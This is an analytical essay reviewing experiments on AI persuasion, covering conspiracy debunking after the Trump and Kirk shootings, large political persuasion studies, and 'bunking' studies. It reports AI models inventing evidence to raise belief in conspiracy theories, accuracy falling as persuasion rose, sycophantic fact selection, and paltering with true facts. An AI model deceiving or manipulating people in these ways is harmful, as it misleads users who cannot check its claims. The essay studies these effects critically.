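A fact sheet can present evidence without a conversation. It is cheaper, and an official can check it before anyone reads it. The experiments run after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 compared fact sheets with conversations directly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in its current version, covers 472 people from the Trump experiment, fewer than the 789 mentioned earlier, and 1,042 from the Kirk experiment. All of them held conspiratorial views about the event.

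The researchers randomly assigned each person to a debunking conversation, an unrelated conversation with the AI, or a list of the facts then known. New Atlas reports that the list had 15 items with citations, and that the conversations lasted at least five rounds and just under seven minutes on average.

Participants rated their belief in the theory they had described in their own words. After the Trump shooting, the conversation lowered that rating by 7.0 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 5.6 compared with the fact sheet. After Kirk's death, the figures were 7.5 and 6.5. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about a point compared with the unrelated chat.

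The conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was largest for the exact claim the participant had written down. The AI was given that claim from the start, and a general list could hardly address it. When the researchers asked whether there was any cover-up or conspiracy surrounding the Trump shooting, the conversation beat the fact sheet by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. On trust in the official explanation, it did no better than the fact sheet in either experiment.

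This fits the view that evidence changes minds when it addresses a person's own reasons. But the fact sheet also made no argument and left readers to work out what it implied about their theory. A fairer comparison would use a page written to refute the participant's particular theory, with no chance to reply.

The Trump experiment also makes the role of facts less clear. The AI had few facts to offer, because the gunman had left no manifesto and little was known about his motives, yet belief fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment, where more information was available. The researchers used a language model to sort the AI's sentences by strategy and had people validate the procedure. The share of sentences using facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in earlier conversations about classic conspiracy theories. The AI more often urged caution while so little was known,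 asked open questions and recommended credible sources.

Much of this is still argument. If nobody has yet found evidence of a plot, that is a reason to be less sure there was one, and the researchers count pointing this out as facts and logic. The AI also told people that unfounded theories disrespect victims and their families, which may be true but isn't evidence about whether a plot existed. By the definition used here, a person who lowered their rating for that reason was influenced non-rationally. Such appeals were 7.4 percentage points more common in the Kirk conversations than in the classic ones. The researchers did not vary these appeals separately, so how much they contributed to the lower ratings is unknown.

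### A chatbot that mainly asked questions

The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* asked believers for their reasons and then for their doubts, without introducing facts, and their belief fell. Street epistemology means asking people how they arrived at their beliefs and how reliable that route was. The result at first seems to contradict the idea that people need counterevidence to change their minds.

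The comparison groups make this much less impressive. Without a chatbot, some participants wrote down their reservations about the theory, and others wrote down their reasons for believing it. Belief fell significantly in both of these groups and in the chatbot group, with no significant differences among the three. A fourth group wrote down their reservations about an ordinary claim about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in that claim fell by about as much.

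The study had no group that did nothing between the two ratings. For each participant, the researchers chose a theory the participant had rated between 6 and 10 out of 10, preferably close to 8, so regression to the mean could account for some of the fall in every group. It would explain why listing reasons in favour of a theory seemed to weaken belief in it. The researchers prefer the explanation that people overestimate how well they understand their beliefs and lose confidence when they have to spell them out. Both could be true, and an untreated group would have shown how much each contributes.

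So the results from the question-asking chatbot don't overturn the null result in *Just the Facts*, which, unlike the chatbot study, included a control conversation. The researchers who tested the chatbot argue that prompting reflection respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation. But if such prompts weaken belief in ordinary claims as much as in conspiracy theories, they make people less sure without helping them judge which beliefs to doubt.

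### Facts and other tactics in political conversations

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political attitudes rather than factual beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The figures below come from the July 2025 preprint, not the later version in *Science*.

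Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then talked with a model instructed to argue for one side. The issues included housing costs, immigration and public sector strikes, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. They then rated the same statements again. The persuasive conversations shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had none.

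For comparison, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5. The message alone must have moved people by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of what the conversation achieved. It did much better than the fact sheet did against conspiracy theories. A likely reason is that the political message argued for the very position the scale measured, while the fact sheet only listed what was known. Conversation still helps, but some of its apparent advantage in the assassination experiments probably came from comparing it with a text that made no argument. The comparison with the 200-word message doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue either, because the model can include much more content in seven turns.

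Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the model's strategy. In the basic version they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The other instructions were:

- to present plenty of facts and evidence;
- to draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing, as in deep canvassing;
- to tell stories and share personal experiences;
- to show that other people, especially similar ones, hold the view;
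- to connect the position to the person's core moral values, known as moral reframing;
- to use the rhetoric of debates in the British Parliament;
- to choose freely among all of these.

Instructing the model to present facts moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although earlier research had suggested that both could work when people try to persuade each other.

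This is a less strict test of content than the one in *Just the Facts*, because none of the instructions forbade evidence. A model told to tell stories would still have mentioned some facts. The facts instruction made the model 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did, so the model kept most of its persuasive power without any special emphasis on facts.

### More claims, more persuasion

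To see why the facts instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims the models made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

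The figure comes from comparing instructions, which change more than the number of claims. A model told to listen first asks more questions and makes fewer claims, and either change could make it less persuasive. Random assignment gives a trustworthy estimate of an instruction's total effect, but it doesn't show that the claims caused that effect. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be almost any strength.

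The experiments on training show the same limit. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how replies would change people's opinions. At every turn, it chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points. A small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

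The reward model also increased the number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as further support for the importance of information. But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those would add about a third of a point and leave some 2 points unexplained. Most of the reward model's effect must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims, clearer writing or a tactic that nobody counted. The researchers estimate that information density, the most important factor they identified, accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all their conditions, so other causes account for more than half.

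Model size, which people often worry about, mattered less than later training. Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the comparison between training and size is likely to hold for longer than the scores.

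Personalization added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The researchers tried several methods, from showing the model a participant's first rating and written reasons to training it with data on age, gender, education, ideology and party. This need not contradict the conspiracy experiments, where the researchers thought tailoring was essential, because models without personal data could still respond to what the participant typed. The small gain came from giving the model information about the person before the conversation began. A conspiracy believer may also have unusual evidence that the AI needs to know about to rebut, whereas the arguments over strikes or immigration are familiar, and much the same ones will work for many people.

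### Less accurate as they became more persuasive

Factual claims persuaded people best, but many were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate all 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. The ratings correlated well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on the 198 messages.

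Accuracy fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to concentrate on facts:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5's figures differ a good deal between the two experiments, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the drop appears every time. With GPT-4o, it came as the number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. A model that has to produce that many facts may run out of good ones.

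Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered accuracy in the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained those models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be the most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the study. Those conversations contained 22 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

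Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims did the persuading by telling one model to make up information. It persuaded people no better than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making many claims.

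I find the second analysis more informative than the first, because telling the model to invent things raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which could hardly have changed anyone's opinion. Both analyses also test whether false claims are more persuasive, but a reader who weighs evidence well should find them less persuasive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tests whether truth has an advantage when the same model argues each side.

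Participants in these experiments had little chance to check the AI's claims. At 25 claims in nine minutes, a participant has about 20 seconds for each, including the time spent typing replies. Trusting the claims becomes an unreliable way to reach the truth when the instruction that makes the AI produce more of them also makes it produce more errors. Trust was safer in the 2024 debunking conversations, because the professional fact-checker rated nearly all the sampled claims true and the evidence supported the AI's position on most of the theories.

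### Compared with professional persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted in 2025 that if AI persuades by supplying information, it should have an advantage even over skilled people, because no human can recall and type facts as fast as AI can. They tested this prediction in a paper published in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported that AI was better at changing attitudes than both laypeople and elite competitive debaters.

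They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more (interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI also raised charitable donations by between 16.6 and 26.0 percentage points over the control, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers.

Participants in the donation experiment rated their partner on seven things that might lead people to give. Two were providing information about the issue and about what a donation would achieve. The others included stirring emotions, making people anticipate regret, helping them plan how to act, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven.

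Because AI scored higher on every rating, the ratings are little help in identifying which cause mattered. People who have just decided to give may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so the ratings may be a result of persuasion rather than an explanation of it. Higher scores for AI on information and lower scores on emotion would have been much stronger evidence that information was the cause.

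The medium also favoured the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people aloud, where they can use their voice and react to a face, but in these experiments they had to type. The result therefore applies to written conversation, where producing relevant text quickly is a big advantage. It is consistent with the idea that information drives AI persuasion, but also with an advantage in fluency or patience. Slowing the AI to human typing speed, or giving the canvassers prepared facts to paste in, would help distinguish these explanations.

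## Whether the same conversations can spread false beliefs

In the 2024 debunking experiments, nearly all the theories were false and the AI argued against them. Participants ended up closer to the truth, but the AI might have moved them just as far from it if it had argued for the theories. To test this, researchers need the same AI to argue for and against the same kind of claim, with similar participants in each group.

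*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. The paper uses "bunking" to mean a conversation in which the AI argues for a conspiracy theory. The figures below come from the July 2026 version. The earlier version was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

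### Recruiting people who were unsure

Believers and sceptics differ in many psychological traits. If an experiment tried to talk believers out of a claim and sceptics into it, and one group moved further, nobody could tell whether the arguments or the people were responsible.

Costello and colleagues instead asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explain why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model screened out answers that sounded like firm belief or rejection. Participants then rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so everyone had some room to move either way. The researchers then randomly assigned them to bunking or debunking. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

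None of the experiments had a control conversation, because earlier work had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else. The results therefore measure how much each group changed from its starting point. Any general drift in the ratings would make the effect look stronger in one group and weaker in the other, but would not affect the gap between the two groups.

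### Belief rose about as much as it fell

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Their average starting belief was 55. Bunking raised it by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1), and debunking lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). Bunking's effect was 1.5 points larger, but the difference was not significant. The interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 in favour of bunking, so any average advantage for debunking is probably small.

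Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, which anyone could use at the time, with 814 people, and its safeguards made little difference. The model tried to bunk in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. Belief rose by 11.9 points after bunking and fell by 12.9 after debunking. In one extreme case, a participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

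In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking, a difference the averages don't show. Bunking led many people to think their theory might have something to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon theirs. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the scale probably accounts for part of the difference. A person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

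Participants in Study 1 didn't rate the AI lower when it misled them. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength after bunking and 3.84 after debunking. They also said the bunking AI told them more that was new to them and was less adversarial. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking.

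These differences are small, and they probably arose in part because participants had chosen theories they found half credible. The debunking AI contradicted them, while the bunking AI supported their suspicions. Study 2 produced similar ratings of the AI's arguments. However, Costello and colleagues report higher ratings for debunking in an analysis that pools all four experiments and includes only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the preference for the bunking AI is better established for GPT-4o than for the newer models in Study 4.

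Truth may also have the smallest persuasive advantage among uncertain people. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers were more persuasive when they were right only if people were already confident of their answers. In each participant's first conversation, which concerned such an answer, an adviser that disagreed with them changed their mind 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. People who are confidently right presumably have better reasons than people who are confidently wrong, so they are better able to resist a bad argument. A person with no settled view has little to check an argument against. The near-equal effects of bunking and debunking may therefore not apply to people who know the subject well.

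### Correcting the false claims afterwards

Before participants in the bunking group left, the researchers told them in writing that the AI might have used false or invented information. Participants then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o. It had the transcript of the first conversation and the instructions the first AI had been given, and it rebutted the false claims one by one.

In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after bunking and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. The participant whose belief about aircraft trails had reached 99% finished at 10%. So people who had just come to believe a false theory more strongly were still open to evidence against it.

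The conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, along with an admission that the AI might have lied, and the correcting model had access to exactly what the first one had claimed. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled may never find out, and a fact-checker would rarely have a record of what they were told. The researchers also took no rating between the written notice and the second conversation, so they can't say how much of the fall came from new evidence and how much from learning about the deception. Both are reasonable grounds for lowering a rating. If a theory's only support came from a source that turns out to be dishonest, that support is gone even before anyone rebuts the theory.

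### Telling the AI to use only true claims

The instructions in Studies 1 and 2 explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues instead told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Among 818 people, debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from its effect in the earlier studies. Bunking raised belief by only 4.55 points (interval 2.51 to 6.58), about a third of its earlier effect. The researchers call these results exploratory because they had not registered Study 3 separately, although they chose the new instruction before collecting any data.

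A second AI with web access checked the claims. In bunking conversations, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% in Study 2, when the AI was free to lie, to 5.9% in Study 3, when it was not. In debunking conversations, the share was already 4.5% in Study 2 and fell to 4.0%, so the restriction had little effect on the debunking AI's accuracy.

Some of the drop in bunking's effect came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI never really argued for the theory. In these conversations, the AI often began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other conversations, bunking's effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of its effect in Study 2. By these figures, more than half of the drop came from the AI making a weaker case, although the researchers attribute the drop largely to non-compliance.

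They also compared bunking and debunking for theories the AI was willing to argue either way. Debunking was ahead by 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1. This is weak evidence of a truth advantage, but such an advantage makes sense, because an AI that has to rely on true claims should have more good material on the true side.

The result also suggests that people aren't persuaded by just any confident text. The AI persuaded them less when it was instructed to argue for the false side without inventing evidence. That instruction may also have made the AI more hesitant, so the weaker evidence may not be the only reason.

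The instruction is a limited safeguard, because a person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as showing that a model can distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to follow such a rule.

### Newer models and what people would post

In Study 4, the researchers again allowed the AI to invent evidence and randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models. These were among the most advanced at the time, and their developers have since released newer ones.

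| Model told to bunk | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to bunk | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people who were supposed to hear the case for the theory ended up believing it less. A capable model can evidently resist this kind of instruction, but the other three models rarely did.

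Debunking with those three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude was more effective at bunking than at debunking, and Gemini was more effective at debunking. The model that lied most was the least persuasive at bunking. With only three models, this may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that a higher share of lies makes an AI more convincing.

Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2. Bunking had much less influence. The proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. The change was smaller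 still with Gemini, and the proportion fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

In conversations where the AI did as instructed, debunking had about three times as large an effect as bunking on what people would post. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about spreading a claim than about believing it, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone whose belief in a theory has risen from 55 to 70 may find it plausible but still not want to share it. Debunking reduced people's willingness to share conspiracy posts even when it hadn't lowered their belief, which also suggests they are cautious about sharing.

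For ethical reasons, participants didn't post anything. The researchers argue that participants' wish to please them can't explain why bunking changed beliefs but barely changed posts, since that wish should have affected both. But participants may have been embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would publicly promote a conspiracy theory, which could hide some of bunking's effect on what they would really share.

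### When is it reasonable to believe a convincing case?

Bunking and debunking had nearly equal effects, which seems to show that people don't respond to reasons, or at least not well. Costello and colleagues describe AI persuasion as working on the receiver whether or not the claims are true, because it relies on apparent facts that nobody can check in the middle of a conversation. Another possible explanation is that participants reasoned sensibly and the AI deceived them. People often rely on encyclopedias and doctors without checking what they are told, and if a doctor lies, the patient's reasoning isn't usually at fault.

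Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps separate these two readings. Suppose someone thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and an AI then makes a convincing case for it. The new probability depends on how often such a case would appear if the theory were true and how often it would appear if the theory were false. Because the starting odds are even, the new probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

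Suppose a reader starts out thinking a theory is 50% likely to be true, and a convincing case would appear with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After the reader sees a convincing case, that probability should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the AI can argue equally well for anything, a convincing case appears with probability 0.9 either way, and the probability should stay at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%.

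Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* recommends keeping one's earlier view in the second situation. Its author once read a book of fringe ancient history and found it obviously right, then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. If false arguments in a field sound as good as true ones, a reader without expertise should ignore how convincing they sound. But this policy also shuts out good arguments, and people who followed it in the 2024 experiments would have kept their false beliefs. The essay concedes that only people who let arguments change their minds can discover that something basic is wrong.

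Readers seldom know which kind of AI system they are talking to. Suppose one AI conversation in ten comes from a system that will argue for anything, and the other nine come from systems that produce a convincing case for a false theory only 30% of the time. False theories then get a convincing case 36% of the time, and a reader who sees a convincing case for a theory should raise their belief in it from 50% to 71%. If half of all conversations come from the indiscriminate kind, belief should rise only to 60%. So it can be reasonable to believe an AI that turns out to be lying, provided such AIs are rare and the reader cannot recognise them.

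It therefore matters how reliable chatbots normally are. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, was less reassured, because several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, even after it had published articles about them.

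Both tests used claims that chatbots were likely to get wrong, so they probably understate accuracy on everyday questions. The results support giving a chatbot's answer some weight, but not accepting it without question. The chatbots tested had not been told to mislead, so their accuracy is little evidence of how accurate an AI with hidden instructions to persuade would be. Users usually can't tell whether a chatbot has such instructions.

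Participants in Study 1 seem to have treated the AI's case as fairly weak evidence, whether it was bunking or debunking. Bunking raised their average belief in the theory from about 55 to about 69. If the ratings are read as probabilities, Bayes' rule would justify that rise if the AI's case was about 1.8 times as likely to appear for a true theory as for a false one. For debunking, the case would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to appear for a false theory as for a true one. These figures are rough, because an average can hide very different individuals and a slider rating isn't exactly a probability. Participants were too trusting of the bunking AI, which was inventing things, and too cautious with the debunking AI, whose claims were mostly true.

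### Whether people adjust their trust

Reasonable trust in AI should fall when people learn that the AI is unreliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' trust fell only when they saw the correct answers, and then only partly. After four straight errors, an adviser still persuaded people 61% of the time on a fifth question they had been unsure of.

Without answers to compare, people had much less to learn from, so their continued trust in a bad adviser isn't clear proof of bad reasoning. But they did rate the bad adviser as less accurate. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an adviser that was always right 3.0 and one that was always wrong 4.0. They seem to have noticed a problem with the bad adviser and followed its advice anyway. That is hard to excuse as sensible reliance on a good source, especially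 since the instructions had told them the adviser might be wrong.

Even with feedback, people had trouble working out why an adviser was so often wrong. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may still be reliable on other topics, while one instructed to mislead could be wrong on any topic where that serves whoever wrote the instructions.

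However, people weren't only deferring to the AI. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against correct answers that participants were about 95% sure of. A single line stating the wrong answer changed 17% of participants' minds, while a conversation changed 42%. If people had just assumed that the AI knew best, the single line should have worked nearly as well. *Just the Facts* also supports this, since an AI that gave no counterevidence did not measurably lower belief.

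Across the four bunking and debunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. Frequent users may be wary because they have seen AI make mistakes, though they could also differ from other people in many other ways.

On balance, the evidence fits the view that people respond to apparent reasons and don't examine the source closely enough. It is therefore misleading to say that bunking simply bypasses reason, because invented evidence works by giving people what looks like a reason. The AI's behavior is still clearly manipulative, since it was instructed to persuade people whether or not the theory was true.

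The people in the 2024 experiments may still have been right to change their minds, even though bunking also works. A driver has good grounds for following a correct road sign, even if they would also have followed one that someone had turned around. But people who talk to an AI depend on whoever writes its instructions, just as drivers depend on whoever maintains the signs.

### Misleading people with true facts

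An AI can mislead people without lying, by using true statements to create a false impression, which psychologists call "paltering". In Study 2, bunking raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, about the same as the overall average. That comparison isn't randomised, and some theories may offer more suggestive facts than others, but bunking doesn't depend on a large share of false claims.

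Bayes' rule also shows why paltering works. Suppose a suggestive fact, such as a missing document or a witness who changed their story, turns up with probability 0.6 if a theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% and comes across one such fact by chance should move to 60%. Five such facts, if independent, justify 88%.

Now suppose that an AI has looked through a hundred facts and picked out five suggestive ones. It could almost certainly have found five whether or not the theory was true, so they are almost no evidence for it. A reader who takes them for a fair sample will still reach 88%. The facts and the arithmetic are correct, and the reader's only mistake is about how the AI chose the facts. Famous events such as the Kennedy assassination have left thousands of documents and witness statements for an AI to choose from.

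In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The chatbot sometimes flattered the user by choosing whichever fact best supported the opinion the user had just expressed. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened more often as flattery increased, even when the chatbot could report only true facts.

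They then warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering them and fully explained how it chose its facts. This helped a good deal but did not solve the problem. For warned users, a chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than one that could also make things up, probably because misleading selection is harder to detect than invention.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that assuming an AI's examples are a fair sample can mislead even a person with no bias towards their own opinion. As the examples pile up, the person grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

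Both analyses concern flattery, in which the chatbot follows the user's opinion. A bunking AI pushes in one direction whatever the user says, so the rates in the simulation don't carry over. The problem of selection still applies, and it gets worse as the AI presents more material. The AI in the first three bunking and debunking studies made about 35 claims per conversation, of which about a dozen were specific enough to check and relevant to the theory. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes. In Study 4, the AI wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, and the participant about 120. Earlier experiments with political conversations had found that pushing a model to produce more facts could make it less accurate. But even a participant who checked every claim and found it true would not know what the AI had left out.

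## How long the changes last

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave minutes after a conversation. Several teams have since surveyed their participants again, between ten days and ten months later. Belief in conspiracy theories seems to have stayed lower for two months, but more than half of the change in political opinions had disappeared after one month.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

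In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues followed up only the participants in Study 1, who rated their focal belief again after 10 days and after two months. The average rating hardly changed over that time, with an estimated difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3) between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey. Belief may have risen again by a point or two, but probably not by much more.

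About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their old view. The researchers therefore recalculated the treatment effect as if all of them had returned to their first rating. The effect was then 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three quarters of the immediate 16.8. This assumption is pessimistic, because some of these people presumably just missed the invitation.

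The same figure gives a rough estimate of the gap between the groups among the 86% who returned. If the missing 14% add nothing to the gap, it must have been about 14.8 points among those who returned. That is two points below the immediate effect. The difference could easily be chance, but the researchers' description of the effect as "virtually undiminished" may be slightly generous.

The spillover to other theories also lasted. For theories that people had believed at the start but not discussed, belief in the debunking group was about 6 points below the control group right after the conversation and 5.3 points below after two months.

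All these figures predate the 2026 correction. Costello and colleagues say in the description of their corrected data that they kept the original rules for the follow-up analysis, but they give no new follow-up values there. Study 1 shrank by only about 3%, so a large change in the two-month result is unlikely. Study 2 had no follow-up, so the result rests on a single group of participants, which is a bigger weakness.

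### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In the first of their three political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later. GPT-4o's immediate effect had shrunk to 36% of its original size in one set of conversations, which covered ten policy issues, and to 42% in another, which covered many more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with debaters and canvassers, has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten), 2,782 people rated the same statements again. They were just over two thirds of those who had discussed a policy. AI's effect in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers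 had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* concludes that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did. The data can't show that AI's influence lasts longer, because the interval for humans' remaining effect extends up to 1.9 points, about a quarter of their initial effect. AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

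In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Some people may have felt they had already done their share, so asking for a second donation is a harder test than asking for the same opinion twice.

### Beliefs about the next event

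The researchers who tested debunking after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk also ran follow-ups, but they asked about later events instead of the original theories. Their experiments therefore provide evidence on whether doubt carried over to new conspiracy theories, but don't measure how long the original changes lasted.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. The follow-up survey about this second incident included 270 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first, 58% of those eligible. People who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to say that only a powerful few would ever know what had happened (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84), and less likely to expect that the truth would be hidden from most people.

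An early abstract of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described treated participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. This overstates the result, because the odds roughly halved but the probability fell by less. If 50% of the control group held the belief, an odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that about 34% of the debunking group did, a drop of about a third. The questions were also an imprecise measure of conspiracy belief, because a person can expect officials to withhold details without thinking there was a plot.

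The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered. About a month after the debunking conversations, 872 of the 1,042 believers answered questions about a mass shooting and arson attack at a Mormon church in Michigan. Debunking had made no detectable difference to their suspicions about the attack. The estimated change was a fall of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.4. The researchers suggest this was because fewer people held conspiracy beliefs about the church attack to begin with. The subject may also matter, since the second Trump incident closely resembled the first, while the church attack had no obvious link to Kirk.

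The debunking group scored 3.3 points lower than the controls on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. This difference was barely significant, and differences in who came back may have exaggerated it. On one question, people in the debunking group who returned had been less suspicious than those who didn't, while those who returned in the control group had been more suspicious. When the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

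In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people whose conspiracy beliefs about Kirk's death fell further during the experiment were later less suspicious in general. About 12% of the earlier change reappeared in beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in general conspiracy beliefs. The researchers consider this only suggestive because the size of each person's drop in belief was not randomly assigned. They think a hidden common cause is unlikely, though, because the first two ratings were only minutes apart.

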